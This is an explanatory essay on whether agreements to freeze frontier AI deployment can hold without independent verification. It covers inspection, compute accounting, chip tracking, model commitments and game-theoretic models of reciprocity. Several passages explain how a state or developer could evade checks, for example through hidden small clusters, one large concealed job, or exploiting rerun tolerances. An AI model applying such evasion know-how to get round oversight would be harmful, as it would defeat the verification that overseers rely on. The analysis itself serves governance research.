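# Whether agreements to freeze the deployment of new AI capabilities can hold without independent verification

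## What a deployment freeze is and what it means for one to hold

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, announced that it had paused the general release of new models and limited its own staff's use of one, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. It had also postponed training its next model from November to January. Nobody outside the company could check this against a public record, because Anthropic's own documents were the only source for both the old and new dates, as the newsletter Tech Trenches pointed out in *Same Song, New Ticker*.

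A deployment freeze is a commitment or order not to put AI capabilities beyond a stated level into use, for a stated time or until a stated condition is met. A government can impose one, rivals can agree on one, and a single company can adopt one. The term is narrower than "pause" in its everyday sense. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, said in a post that it would rather never build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) than lose control of it, and asked every leading developer to promise the same. According to Tech Trenches, the post contained no numeric threshold, timeline or enforcement body. It is hard to say what act would break such a promise, so it is better called a statement of principle than a freeze.

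An unreleased model does not prove that a freeze is in place. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", which seemed stronger than Mythos, its top model at the time, and which it had no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company said it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to sell. Anthropic had made no promise about Model 2, so it could have decided to release the model the next day without breaking one.

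### From training to general release

Training a model starts with pretraining, usually the largest stage, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. This takes a great deal of compute (the chips and processing needed to train or run a model). Further training then shapes how the model behaves. The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer uses the unreleased model for its own work, such as writing code or doing research. After that, the developer may give limited access to chosen outsiders. Anthropic did so in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it kept from the public but offered to more than 50 partner organisations for finding and patching flaws in critical software, according to *Inside Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). The last stage, which many models never reach, is general release to the public or to any paying customer.

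A freeze can apply at any of these points, and what it forbids changes each time.

| Where the freeze applies | What the developer may not do | What the developer may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Start the large training run for a new model | Use and sell the models it has; run smaller experiments |
| Internal deployment | Put the new model to work on its own code, data or research | Train and test the model |
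| Limited access | Give the model to chosen partners | Train the model and use it in-house |
| General release | Offer the model to the public or any paying customer | Train it, use it in-house and share it with partners |

A hold on pretraining is not strictly a deployment freeze, since it delays the making of a model and not its use. Such a hold can also be partial. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during its pretraining delay, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected that work to make up part of the lost time, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). A freeze on internal deployment can be partial too. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) describes a new 14-day wait at Anthropic that bars a newly trained frontier model (one at or near the highest capability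 yet reached) from only one use, research on making future models more capable.

The most important gap is in a freeze on general release, which doesn't restrict what a developer does before release. Anthropic's staff were using Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, data generation and agentic work, meaning tasks that a model carries through many steps by itself. A promise never to release Model 2 would not have required Anthropic to stop any of this. Internal use of this kind may be what moves a developer ahead. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the change to help from AI itself. A developer can therefore comply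 fully with a release freeze and still extend its lead.

Developers' written policies treat development and deployment separately. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve such policies then existing. It lists nine companies with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development, but only six appear on both lists. Amazon, Naver and xAI had a condition only for deployment, and Magic and NVIDIA had one only for development. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards against misuse before the company deploys a model with "High" capability. For a model with "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company ever plans to deploy the model.

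News coverage often confuses the stages. Johnson applied Anthropic's six weeks to the pause on release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguished the two stages and applied the six weeks to pretraining. A reader who expected no releases for six weeks might mistake a December launch for a breach (an act the freeze forbids, whether or not anyone notices it), when the company had promised only to improve its safeguards first.

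### Four kinds of freeze

The simplest kind of freeze is one that a single party decides on by itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls Anthropic's steps "voluntary and unilateral", and a company that makes such a commitment can also end it by itself. The company may still have a rival in mind, and Johnson read the essay as a warning that Anthropic would not stand by while competitors passed it.

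Parallel restraint without a written agreement, in which each party holds back because the others do, is harder to recognise. It rests on reciprocity, which means keeping a limit only while the other side keeps it, and answering a breach in kind. In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities, while Anthropic was keeping Model 2 in-house. These were separate decisions, though they could look like mutual restraint. Each company gave its own reasons, and in Axios' account neither was waiting for the other. Either could have reversed course without giving the other a grievance.

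The parties to a negotiated agreement settle its terms in a text, which they can cite in a dispute over a breach. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the example of states agreeing to allow wide use of powerful models only after an evaluation finds their risks manageable. Many agreements about AI are not freezes. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 2026, companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but that pledge alone does not stop any model from being deployed. The incident hotline that the United States set up with China in the same year is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting what either side may build.

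A legal order comes from a state that can punish disobedience, but how much it forbids depends on how it is drafted. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei's proposed law would let regulators block internal training or deployment as well as commercial releases. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress a few weeks earlier was far narrower. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have gone to court to stop a model, and only if the model posed an imminent danger of more than a billion dollars in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

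The same freeze can be of different kinds for different parties. If the US government ordered American developers to freeze deployment, the order would legally bind them, but to the Chinese government the freeze would be a unilateral decision that the US could reverse at any time.

### Monitoring and independent verification

Monitoring means gathering information, by any means, about what a party is doing. Anyone can do it, including the party itself. In independent verification, a body that the party does not control judges whether the party is complying, using access that the party cannot withdraw at will. An inspector is a person this body sends to examine sites and records and to question staff. National technical means are a state's own methods of monitoring another state without its help, such as satellites and signals intelligence.

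A company's report on itself is only monitoring, but it can still be some evidence. Anthropic had mentioned a pretraining delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, and since a false statement there carries legal risk, even the scornful Tech Trenches believed that something had changed. But such a report cannot rule out that the company would have done the same thing anyway. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training regardless, and nothing in the announcement settles the question.

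A company that hires an auditor adds an outside check, but it also picks the auditor, sets the questions and may control what the auditor publishes. The lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access for outside evaluators has this weakness. Evaluators in that tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Even if an auditor on these terms is entirely honest, the public would hear of a breach only if the company allowed it.

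The difficult case is embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that they can verify whether a company is keeping its safety commitments. A team from METR began working this way in October 2026, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced. NDTV reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public.

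People in that position could probably tell whether a large training run had started, so some outsiders may have been able to check the November holds. But according to METR's own list of its work, its reviews of Anthropic that autumn covered the company's risk reports, not the holds. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi argues that developers haven't given the full access they promised because they have intellectual property to protect, and the exclusions in METR's terms at least partly support him. The larger problem is that Anthropic chose its evaluators and gave them access voluntarily, so it can withdraw that access unless a contract or a law says otherwise. METR's presence is therefore very good monitoring, and it would become independent verification if someone other than Anthropic guaranteed the access, as Amodei's proposed legislation might.

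A foreign inspector with a right of entry under a treaty meets the definition, even though a state can still refuse entry. Baker and colleagues note that the other parties could presume a violation from a refusal to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or the treaty could make refusal itself a violation. "At will" therefore has to mean "without consequences", since the checked party can still end the access. Even then, the inspector's judgement may be incomplete. Baker and colleagues separate checking declared uses of compute from making sure there are no undeclared ones, and an inspector who visits every declared data centre has done only the first.

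National technical means are independent enough, since they don't depend on access granted by the state being watched, but they may not support a judgement. In a working paper that has not yet been formally peer reviewed, Baker and colleagues count intelligence work among six possible layers of verification, but they call its effectiveness unclear and its findings harder for third parties to verify. A government may therefore be sure of a breach but unable to convince anyone else.

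### Three tests of holding

People who say that a freeze "held" can mean quite different things by it.

People who say a freeze held may mean that it lasted its term, so nobody called it off before its time ran out or its condition was met. This is the easiest test to pass. A freeze can pass it even if a party cheats in secret, and a party that decides for itself whether the condition is met can hardly fail. Anthropic said it would extend the pretraining delay if its progress on safety did not satisfy it by January, and only Anthropic could say whether it was satisfied.

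Saying that a freeze held may mean that it survived a suspected breach. In this case, one party has reason to believe that another is cheating but cannot prove it. The freeze survives if the suspicious party keeps to its own limit anyway, or does so long enough for the two to settle the doubt. Without independent verification, an innocent party struggles to show that it is complying, so suspicion can keep growing even when no one is cheating.

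Or they may mean that it survived a proven breach. The parties know what happened and who did it, and they keep or restore the limit, perhaps after some penalty. The forbidden conduct also has to stop, because a freeze exists only in name if everyone knows about the cheating and it continues.

Suppose two developers agree not to release models above a certain level for six months, and in the third month one of them starts producing software surprisingly fast. Its rival suspects that it is using a powerful new model internally. That would not be a breach if the freeze covers only general release. If the freeze also covers internal deployment, the rival has reason to suspect a breach but no proof, and suspicion alone can end the agreement. Leaked records of the model in use would prove the breach, but the rival might find that easier to accept, because it would then know how large the breach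 was and could ask for specific compensation.

### Where the three views part

One view is that a freeze needs inspectors or an equivalent check, because a party that cannot confirm its rival's restraint will eventually abandon its own. Another is that reciprocity and self-interest can be enough, because each party may prefer mutual restraint to a race and can respond to cheating by deploying too. The most pessimistic view is that a freeze would fail even with inspectors, because the gains from cheating are too large and nobody can force a cheater to stop.

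Whether a freeze can hold without independent verification depends largely on whether breaches are visible. General release is public, so other parties would see a forbidden launch. Internal deployment and training happen out of public view, and someone who trusts reciprocity to enforce a freeze on general release may well doubt that it can enforce one on internal deployment or training.

The views also differ on how much a party gains by cheating. The danger is breakout, which means leaving or cheating on a freeze fast enough to gain a lasting advantage before others respond. In a passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He was arguing that a six-week delay is a real sacrifice, so he had some reason to make the gaps sound small. If he is right,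 a few months of hidden work could change who leads. Reasonable people disagree about whether such a lead would last or the others would catch up within the year.

Freezes also differ in who can punish a breach. If a company breaks its own promise, its customers, investors and staff can punish it, provided they find out and care. Under parallel restraint, the only penalty is that the rival stops holding back too, which makes both less safe. Courts can enforce a legal order within one country, but no court can compel the United States or China to keep an agreement between them. An inspector can provide evidence of a breach, but someone else has to impose the penalty.

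## The case that a freeze needs inspectors or an equivalent check

People who think a freeze needs inspectors start from what a country loses by stopping alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. The paper comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. The team wants to halt work towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Its six-month figure was rough, though Amodei's estimate of late 2026 was not far from it. Baker and colleagues add that if the danger is a system that would help terrorists get weapons of mass destruction, a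 country that holds back alone falls behind and is hardly any safer, because somebody else can still build the system.

The next premise is that Washington and Beijing can each see that the other would gain by carrying on in secret. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes US Vice President JD Vance, who, when asked about pausing dangerous AI development, answered that he didn't know, partly because China might not pause as well.

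On this view, neither side will stop unless it can see that the other has. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only for a side with enough confidence that its rival is constrained too. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in the Oxford-led study *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual cheating. When the game is repeated, the threat of later punishment can sustain restraint, but only if the players can find out who cheated.

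A rival's own report is little help, since a cheating party would file the same report as a compliant one. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, therefore treats self-reporting as no replacement for outside oversight.

The weakest step in the argument is from the claim that each side would like to see whether the other is complying to the claim that each side must. Harack and colleagues themselves give a counterexample. States spent decades on the Chemical Weapons Convention before they had a solution for verification, but they accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without any verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. The argument therefore depends on how much a side could gain from a hidden breach, and its proponents think that with AI the gain may be large.

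Some opponents of a freeze agree that it would need verification. According to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, said of China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify" and concluded that the United States shouldn't slow down. He and MIRI's team agree that an unchecked freeze would be foolish, but they disagree about whether anyone can do the checking.

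In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. The signatories wanted the option of slowing down together, which is less than asking for a freeze, and someone could sign while believing that some freezes hold without inspectors. IFP itself recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. The Oxford study examines which agreements states could check but endorses none of them. MIRI's team has gone furthest by writing a treaty.

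### A draft treaty with numbers in it

The MIRI draft keeps new capabilities out of deployment by stopping developers from creating them. It limits training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips carry out. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. For further training of existing models, the ban starts at 10^23. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the treaty would forbid anyone to repeat that run. People could still use the models they already had.

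For a run in the middle band, the developer first reports its training code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors then check on site that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and the run can't start until both have agreed in writing. The inspectors may not take away any data or storage devices. A central technical body coordinates the work, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. The verification is therefore independent mostly because the rival's inspectors are in the building.

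A thousand Nvidia H100s, the draft's reference chip, could do 10^24 operations in about 29 days. An H100 can do at most 990 trillion operations a second, but real training runs get less out of a chip, and 400 trillion (4 × 10^14) is a reasonable figure. At that rate, a thousand chips do 4 × 10^17 operations a second and would need 2.5 million seconds. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes, alongside Scher and colleagues' views on finding a site of each size.

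| H100-class chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | How hard the site is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | About 5 years | Probably very hard |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Easy |

The second row should worry anyone who wants to rely on this treaty, because a hidden site of 1,000 chips could make a forbidden model in a month, and the treaty's drafters are unsure whether anyone would find the site. Very large sites are easy to find, but one with 100,000 chips could exceed the treaty's limit in a single working day. An inspector who visits once a month would arrive too late to stop that, so the draft gives inspectors continuing physical access to the chips.

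The draft sets the cut-off at 16 chips, worth about $500,000 at 2025 prices. Anyone with a larger cluster would have to keep it at a declared site, and governments would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. Training on 16 chips would take five years according to the table, or two according to Scher and colleagues, who assume more efficient training. The cut-off looks safe on either figure, but it wouldn't stay safe as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After two years at that rate, 16 chips could do in about 200 days what takes five years in the table.

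This is why the draft also restricts research into better training methods. Checking research means keeping track of the people who can do it. The authors think only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills, so interviews and intelligence work might cover them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses how that might work, as well as the risk that studies of this kind could also help evaders.

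Scher and colleagues don't claim that any government is ready to sign the treaty. They concede that a covert state project could defeat it even with inspectors in place.

### What the inspectors would do

Inspection begins with a register of chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also from MIRI, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that inspectors visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, while new chips come from only a few factories. Under the MIRI draft, governments would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

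Chips might also report their own location. A chip exchanges signals with servers around the world, and the delay shows roughly where it is. The chip proves its identity by signing its answers with a secret key, so anyone who extracts the key can fake the location. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine methods that could be in place in about a year for checking where chips are, who uses them and what for. They focus on American export controls but think the same checks could help monitor future agreements on AI.

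The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that someone standing next to a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is computing without special tools. An inspector who visits a data centre without them can therefore confirm little more than that the chips are there, a problem that nuclear inspectors don't have.

So the owner has to log each job and show that too few chip-hours are left unexplained for a violation, and the inspector has to audit the log. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and at the speed assumed above, a 10^24 run needs about 700,000 of them. If the owner can account for 95% of the month, 360,000 chip-hours remain unexplained, which is too few for the forbidden run. Over two months the unexplained total reaches 720,000, which is enough, so the inspector has to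 carry the balance forward from month to month.

A log can contain false entries, so the inspector reruns a random sample of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trust and compares the results. Suppose 1% of logged jobs are unapproved work under a false description. The probability that 300 checks all miss them is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of catching at least one. That chance is nearly the same whether the log contains fifty thousand jobs or fifty million.

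The calculation assumes that a cheater spreads forbidden work across many jobs. A developer could instead put the whole run into one job out of 10,000, and 300 random checks would then find it only 3% of the time. Sampling chip-hours at random instead of jobs would select large jobs more often, which brings the chance back to 95% for a run that takes 1% of the chip-hours. The calculation also assumes that a rerun always exposes a false entry. If it works only half the time, the chance falls to 78%. The chance of finding a run at an undeclared site is zero, because its jobs are not in the log.

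Inspectors can also interview staff, who may contradict each other or the records. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because interviews depend on how well accomplices lie. Harack and colleagues wouldn't let an agreement rest on such personnel measures alone, though they value them as a parallel check that states can set up quickly. The more cautious view seems right for a state project, because a cheating government would also have power over the witnesses.

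### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues sort the methods into six layers. One is security features built into AI chips, which could log traces of what the chips do. Two more use devices outside the chips. One of these taps the data passing between chips, and the other uses sensors to measure things like power use, so that an inspector can compare the total with the declared work. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. In their view, any one layer could verify compliance alone if fully built, and several together would cover each other's weak points. But they expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of open problems.

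The reports' estimates of how long this takes vary with the method and the opponent.

| Method | State of the method | Time the reports expect |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site, with cameras | Usable now, given access | None (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Usable now | Little preparation (Baker and colleagues) |
| Location, user and use checks for exported chips | Designs exist | About a year (Avellar and Grunewald) |
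| Monitoring devices outside the chip | Early pilots | As little as several months (Harack and colleagues); under two years to design and test one version (Scher and Thiergart) |
| New security features inside chips | In development | Two to five years (Scher and colleagues); several years to spread (Harack and colleagues) |
| Verified rules for all data-centre computing | Not possible yet | A few years of serious effort (Harack and colleagues) |

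The last row comes from the Oxford study's main finding, that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. They could check some of these with today's hardware. To check rules on how data centres develop and run AI, they would need to install purpose-built verification devices and build a neutral data centre that both sides trust. Harack and colleagues reached this conclusion on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can train models across scattered sites with little loss and that armies will use AI for secret work. Their second finding is that some things will stay very hard to verify, above all AI in weapons and other mobile devices. Their third is that near-term research and policy can reduce the costs and security worries of verification.

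The first finding is blunter in their summary chart, which rates rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable if states adopted them today and verifiable after five years of serious effort. If neither side will stop without a check, no freeze on such computing could hold now. MIRI avoids this conclusion by substituting access for technology. Inspectors who may live in the data centre, look at the code and pull out cables need fewer sophisticated devices. That may well be true, but requiring such access makes it much harder to get states to sign the treaty.

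The time estimates call for caution because they come from people who want this technology to exist. They also come from overlapping teams. Aaron Scher co-wrote both MIRI reports and the Oxford study, and Miles Brundage worked on the Oxford study and on the six layers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate teams would be. Most of the estimates also assume that someone makes the effort, and in 2026 the work was still at the scale of single racks and test clusters. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's own pilot for rerunning declared work on one rack of Nvidia chips. Amodo builds such hardware, so it has a stake in the idea. The paper also describes a testbed at the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes both its failures and its successes.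 Governments should learn more from those results than from another round of estimates.

### Why a running model is harder to check than a training run

The reports deal mostly with training rather than use, which is what a deployment freeze restricts. Harack and colleagues list publishing a model among the acts so visible that no verification regime is necessary, so the case for inspectors depends on the freeze also covering internal deployment.

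A frontier training run is hard to disguise because it uses thousands of connected chips for weeks. A developer can run the finished model on far fewer chips, one request at a time. An approved model and a forbidden one may use the same chips and similar amounts of power, so an inspector has to know which model is answering requests, not just that the chips are answering them. One of the claims Amodo says verification should be able to prove is that the model running on certain chips, for example for a company's own AI research, is a specific one that has passed certain tests.

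Harack and colleagues describe a way to check that a developer is running the approved model. When the parties approve a model, the developer produces a cryptographic commitment to it, a short string that works like a fingerprint. The string reveals nothing about the model, but it lets the developer prove later that a given file is the same one. Devices in the data centre then produce commitments for the code, model and data that the chips actually use. The developer then submits the originals to the neutral data centre, which confirms that they match the commitments and checks them against the rules. An inspector could also feed recorded requests to the approved model and see whether it gives the recorded answers. But the same model can give slightly different answers to the same question on different runs, so the inspector must allow some tolerance, which a cheater will try to exploit.

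All this works only for the copies that the inspector knows about. A trained model is a file of weights, the numbers set by training, and someone can copy that file. Scher and Thiergart point out that many goals require monitoring every running copy. They suggest strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre, and close monitoring of that data centre. Most of the proposals also don't cover small-scale use. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for thousands of chips running over several months, so a research team using a forbidden model on a few dozen chips would escape detection.

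An inspector who knows which model is running may still not know whether the freeze forbids it, because someone has to measure whether its capabilities exceed the permitted level. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluating models is still young and that many important properties may remain impossible to verify even with perfect security. Rules about particular uses are even harder to verify. An outsider checking Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model may work on its successors, for example, would have to see what staff asked the model to do.

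MIRI's draft treaty covers training but not use, partly because of these difficulties. Scher and colleagues write that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which takes more invasive measures. They hoped to act before that point. By 2026 Anthropic's staff were already working with powerful unreleased models, so a freeze that began now might have to include those more invasive measures.

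### The objection that inspection exposes secrets

A check thorough enough to show a rival that a state is complying may also reveal enough to make that state less secure. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off and trace it to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. If no arrangement reveals enough to satisfy one side without revealing too much for the other, there is no agreement, even when both would prefer one to an arms race. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared that they would expose the security apparatus that kept him in power and that foreign governments could use what they learned against him.

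AI makes the trade-off worse in one respect. Someone who copies a model's weights has the model, whereas a nuclear inspector doesn't gain a warhead by seeing one. Training code is nearly as sensitive, and the MIRI draft would require American companies to show theirs to Chinese inspectors and Chinese companies to show theirs to American inspectors. Scher and colleagues admit that sensitive information could leak under their treaty and that the United States would lose its lead.

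The main reply is that an inspector needs the answer to a question, not the data behind it. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, explains that one party can run an agreed program on its private data and give the other the result, along with proof that the right program ran on the right data. In the Oxford scheme, the program runs inside the neutral data centre and only the verdict comes out. The idea also has support in China. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, arguing that properly designed systems can keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, and that cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the model's weights or data.

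Part of the technology is already on sale in recent Nvidia chips, which offer confidential computing. This keeps data hidden while a chip works on it and can certify which program ran. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers this enough for low-sensitivity computations at a limited scale, but expects that the most sensitive ones would first require states to invest seriously in data centre security. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand a determined attack by a well-resourced state, and a freeze between the United States and China has to be designed to withstand such an attack.

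Nvidia is an American company, so Beijing would also have to trust that a security feature in its chips has no hidden second purpose. Beijing can't confirm this by opening a chip, because the techniques that might reveal an advanced chip's full structure would destroy it. This is the strongest reason for putting the check in a separate, simpler device. Harack and colleagues note that such devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two sides could build them together or test them thoroughly. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes recording fingerprints of all the data that enters or leaves a cluster, so that neither side has to trust the other's processors.

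Other methods need hardly any access to secrets, but they check less. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can flow in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still answer users' questions, because that takes little traffic, but it couldn't usefully join a large training run spread over many sites. An inspector could confirm the limit through physical access alone, without seeing any code. This method suits a freeze on training, but it wouldn't prevent the secret use of a forbidden model, because it still allows the chips to answer questions.

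Another difficulty is that armed forces that depend on AI won't want a rival to know where all their chips are. Harack and colleagues propose to monitor such hardware closely while hiding its location, perhaps in data centres inside movable containers. This might protect the declared chips from attack, but it would also give every government a good excuse for having unexplained sites, which would make undeclared sites harder to identify.

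*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published in late November, is the most recent attempt at an answer and a joint work by Chinese and Western researchers. It starts by turning broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. This limits exposure, because an inspector with a narrow question has no reason to see everything else. It then sets out three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The researchers caution that the mechanisms differ in maturity, and that arrangements both countries could accept still need research, testing and talks with the authorities and companies concerned. They also want both sides to be able to trust the research itself, which seems wise, since either country would suspect that a monitoring device designed only by the other was spying on it.

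## The case that reciprocity and self-interest can hold a freeze

According to the Oxford study, repeated play can sustain restraint if the players can find out who cheated, but this leaves open how likely detection has to be. People who would rely on reciprocity think a fairly small chance is often enough. A government or company that prefers mutual restraint to a race has something to lose if its rival catches it cheating. It will comply as long as that expected loss is bigger than what it could gain by cheating, and it can weigh the two without trusting anyone.

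On this view, cheating can be discovered without inspectors. An employee might talk, a spy might find evidence, or the cheater's software might improve faster than anyone can explain. None of these is reliable, but the chance of getting caught grows the longer the cheating continues. Reciprocity also avoids the secrecy problem that makes inspection so hard to agree on, because neither side has to let the other's experts into its data centres.

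### How likely discovery has to be

In a simple game-theory model, two rivals have agreed to keep certain AI models out of use, and in each period (a month, say) each decides whether to comply. If both comply, each gets a payoff of c. A side that cheats while the other complies gets t, and if they race, each gets r. By assumption, t > c > r, so a side gains in the short run by cheating, but both sides prefer the freeze to the race. A payoff in the next period is worth d times the same payoff now, where d is between 0 and 1. The other side notices a breach with probability p in each period, and once it notices, the two race forever.

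Permanent restraint is worth c + dc + d²c and so on, which adds up to c/(1 − d). A permanent race is worth r/(1 − d). A side that cheats for one period gains t − c at once, but with probability p it swaps the first of these streams for the second from the next period onwards. That swap costs d(c − r)/(1 − d) in today's terms, so complying is at least as good as cheating when

p × d(c − r)/(1 − d) ≥ t − c

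or, rearranged,

p ≥ (1 − d)(t − c) / (d(c − r)).

Planning to cheat for more than one period doesn't change the condition, because a cheater who goes undetected in one period faces the same choice in the next.

If the discount factor is d = 0.9, and each period is worth c = 3 to a party under mutual restraint and r = 1 in a race, then permanent restraint is worth 30 and a permanent race 10. A party caught cheating therefore loses 20 from the next period, or 18 in today's terms. If cheating yields t = 5 for one period, the cheat gains 2, and a 2/18, or 11%, chance of discovery is enough to deter it. With that chance in each period, a party that kept cheating would have about a 69% chance of being caught within ten periods.

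| Payoff from cheating alone (t) | Immediate gain (t − c) | Chance of discovery needed per period |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 11% |
| 12 | 9 | 50% |
| 21 | 18 | 100% |
| 30 | 27 | 150%, which is impossible |

In the last row, no monitoring, even by inspectors, would deter cheating, because a cheater certain to be caught would still gain 27 and lose only 18.

Nobody has measured these payoffs for AI, so the numbers are only illustrative. The three views of a freeze disagree about which row describes AI. Someone who thinks AI belongs in the first row can reasonably rely on leaks and spies. In the second row, inspectors may be needed to raise the chance of discovery from 10% or 20% to the necessary 50%. Someone who thinks AI belongs in the last row should expect the freeze to fail with or without inspectors.

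Whether reciprocity can hold a freeze also depends on what the parties freeze. The chance of discovering a forbidden general release is close to 100%, and in this example reciprocity could hold the freeze against any temptation up to 21. The chance of discovering a secret internal deployment may be low while the gain from cheating is high.

Patience matters as much as detection. If d falls from 0.9 to 0.5, then even with the mild temptation of t = 5, the freeze holds only if cheating is certain to be discovered. A politician facing an election or a company that must soon raise money may well discount the future that heavily. Slow reactions have the same effect as impatience, because a cheater enjoys its gains for longer before the race starts.

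### False alarms and temporary races

So far neither side ever accuses an innocent rival. Suppose instead that in each period there is a 2% chance that something harmless looks like a breach and sets off the permanent race. The freeze is now worth less, because it will eventually end by mistake. Its value V satisfies

V = 3 + 0.9 × (0.98V + 0.02 × 10)

which gives about 26.9 instead of 30. Losing the freeze therefore costs only 0.9 × (26.9 − 10), or about 15.3. To deter a gain of 2, cheating has to raise the chance of an alarm by 2/15.3, or 13 percentage points. Adding the 2% that would occur anyway brings the required chance to about 15%.

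The increase from 11% to 15% is modest, but false alarms have a large effect on how long the freeze lasts. Even if deterrence works as intended and neither rival cheats, a 2% chance of a false alarm each period gives them a slightly better than even chance of ending up in a race within 35 periods, which is about three years if a period is a month.

Economists have studied this problem in cartels. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, asked how a cartel could enforce its own agreement when demand is uncertain. The members want to limit output to keep prices high, but they can see only the market price, not how much the others produce. The price falls when a member cheats, but also when customers buy less. In the model, the firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they return to ordinary competition for a fixed time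 and then cut output again.

No firm in Green and Porter's model ever cheats, but price wars still happen. Every firm knows that weak demand caused the low price, but still takes part in the punishment. If firms ignored low prices, cheating would no longer carry a risk, and restraint would stop being in anyone's interest. Green and Porter give an example in which a price war starts about once a year and lasts ten weeks, with figures close to Porter's estimates for an American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. The cartel outlasts each price war, so an observer would be wrong to take one as a sign that it had ended.

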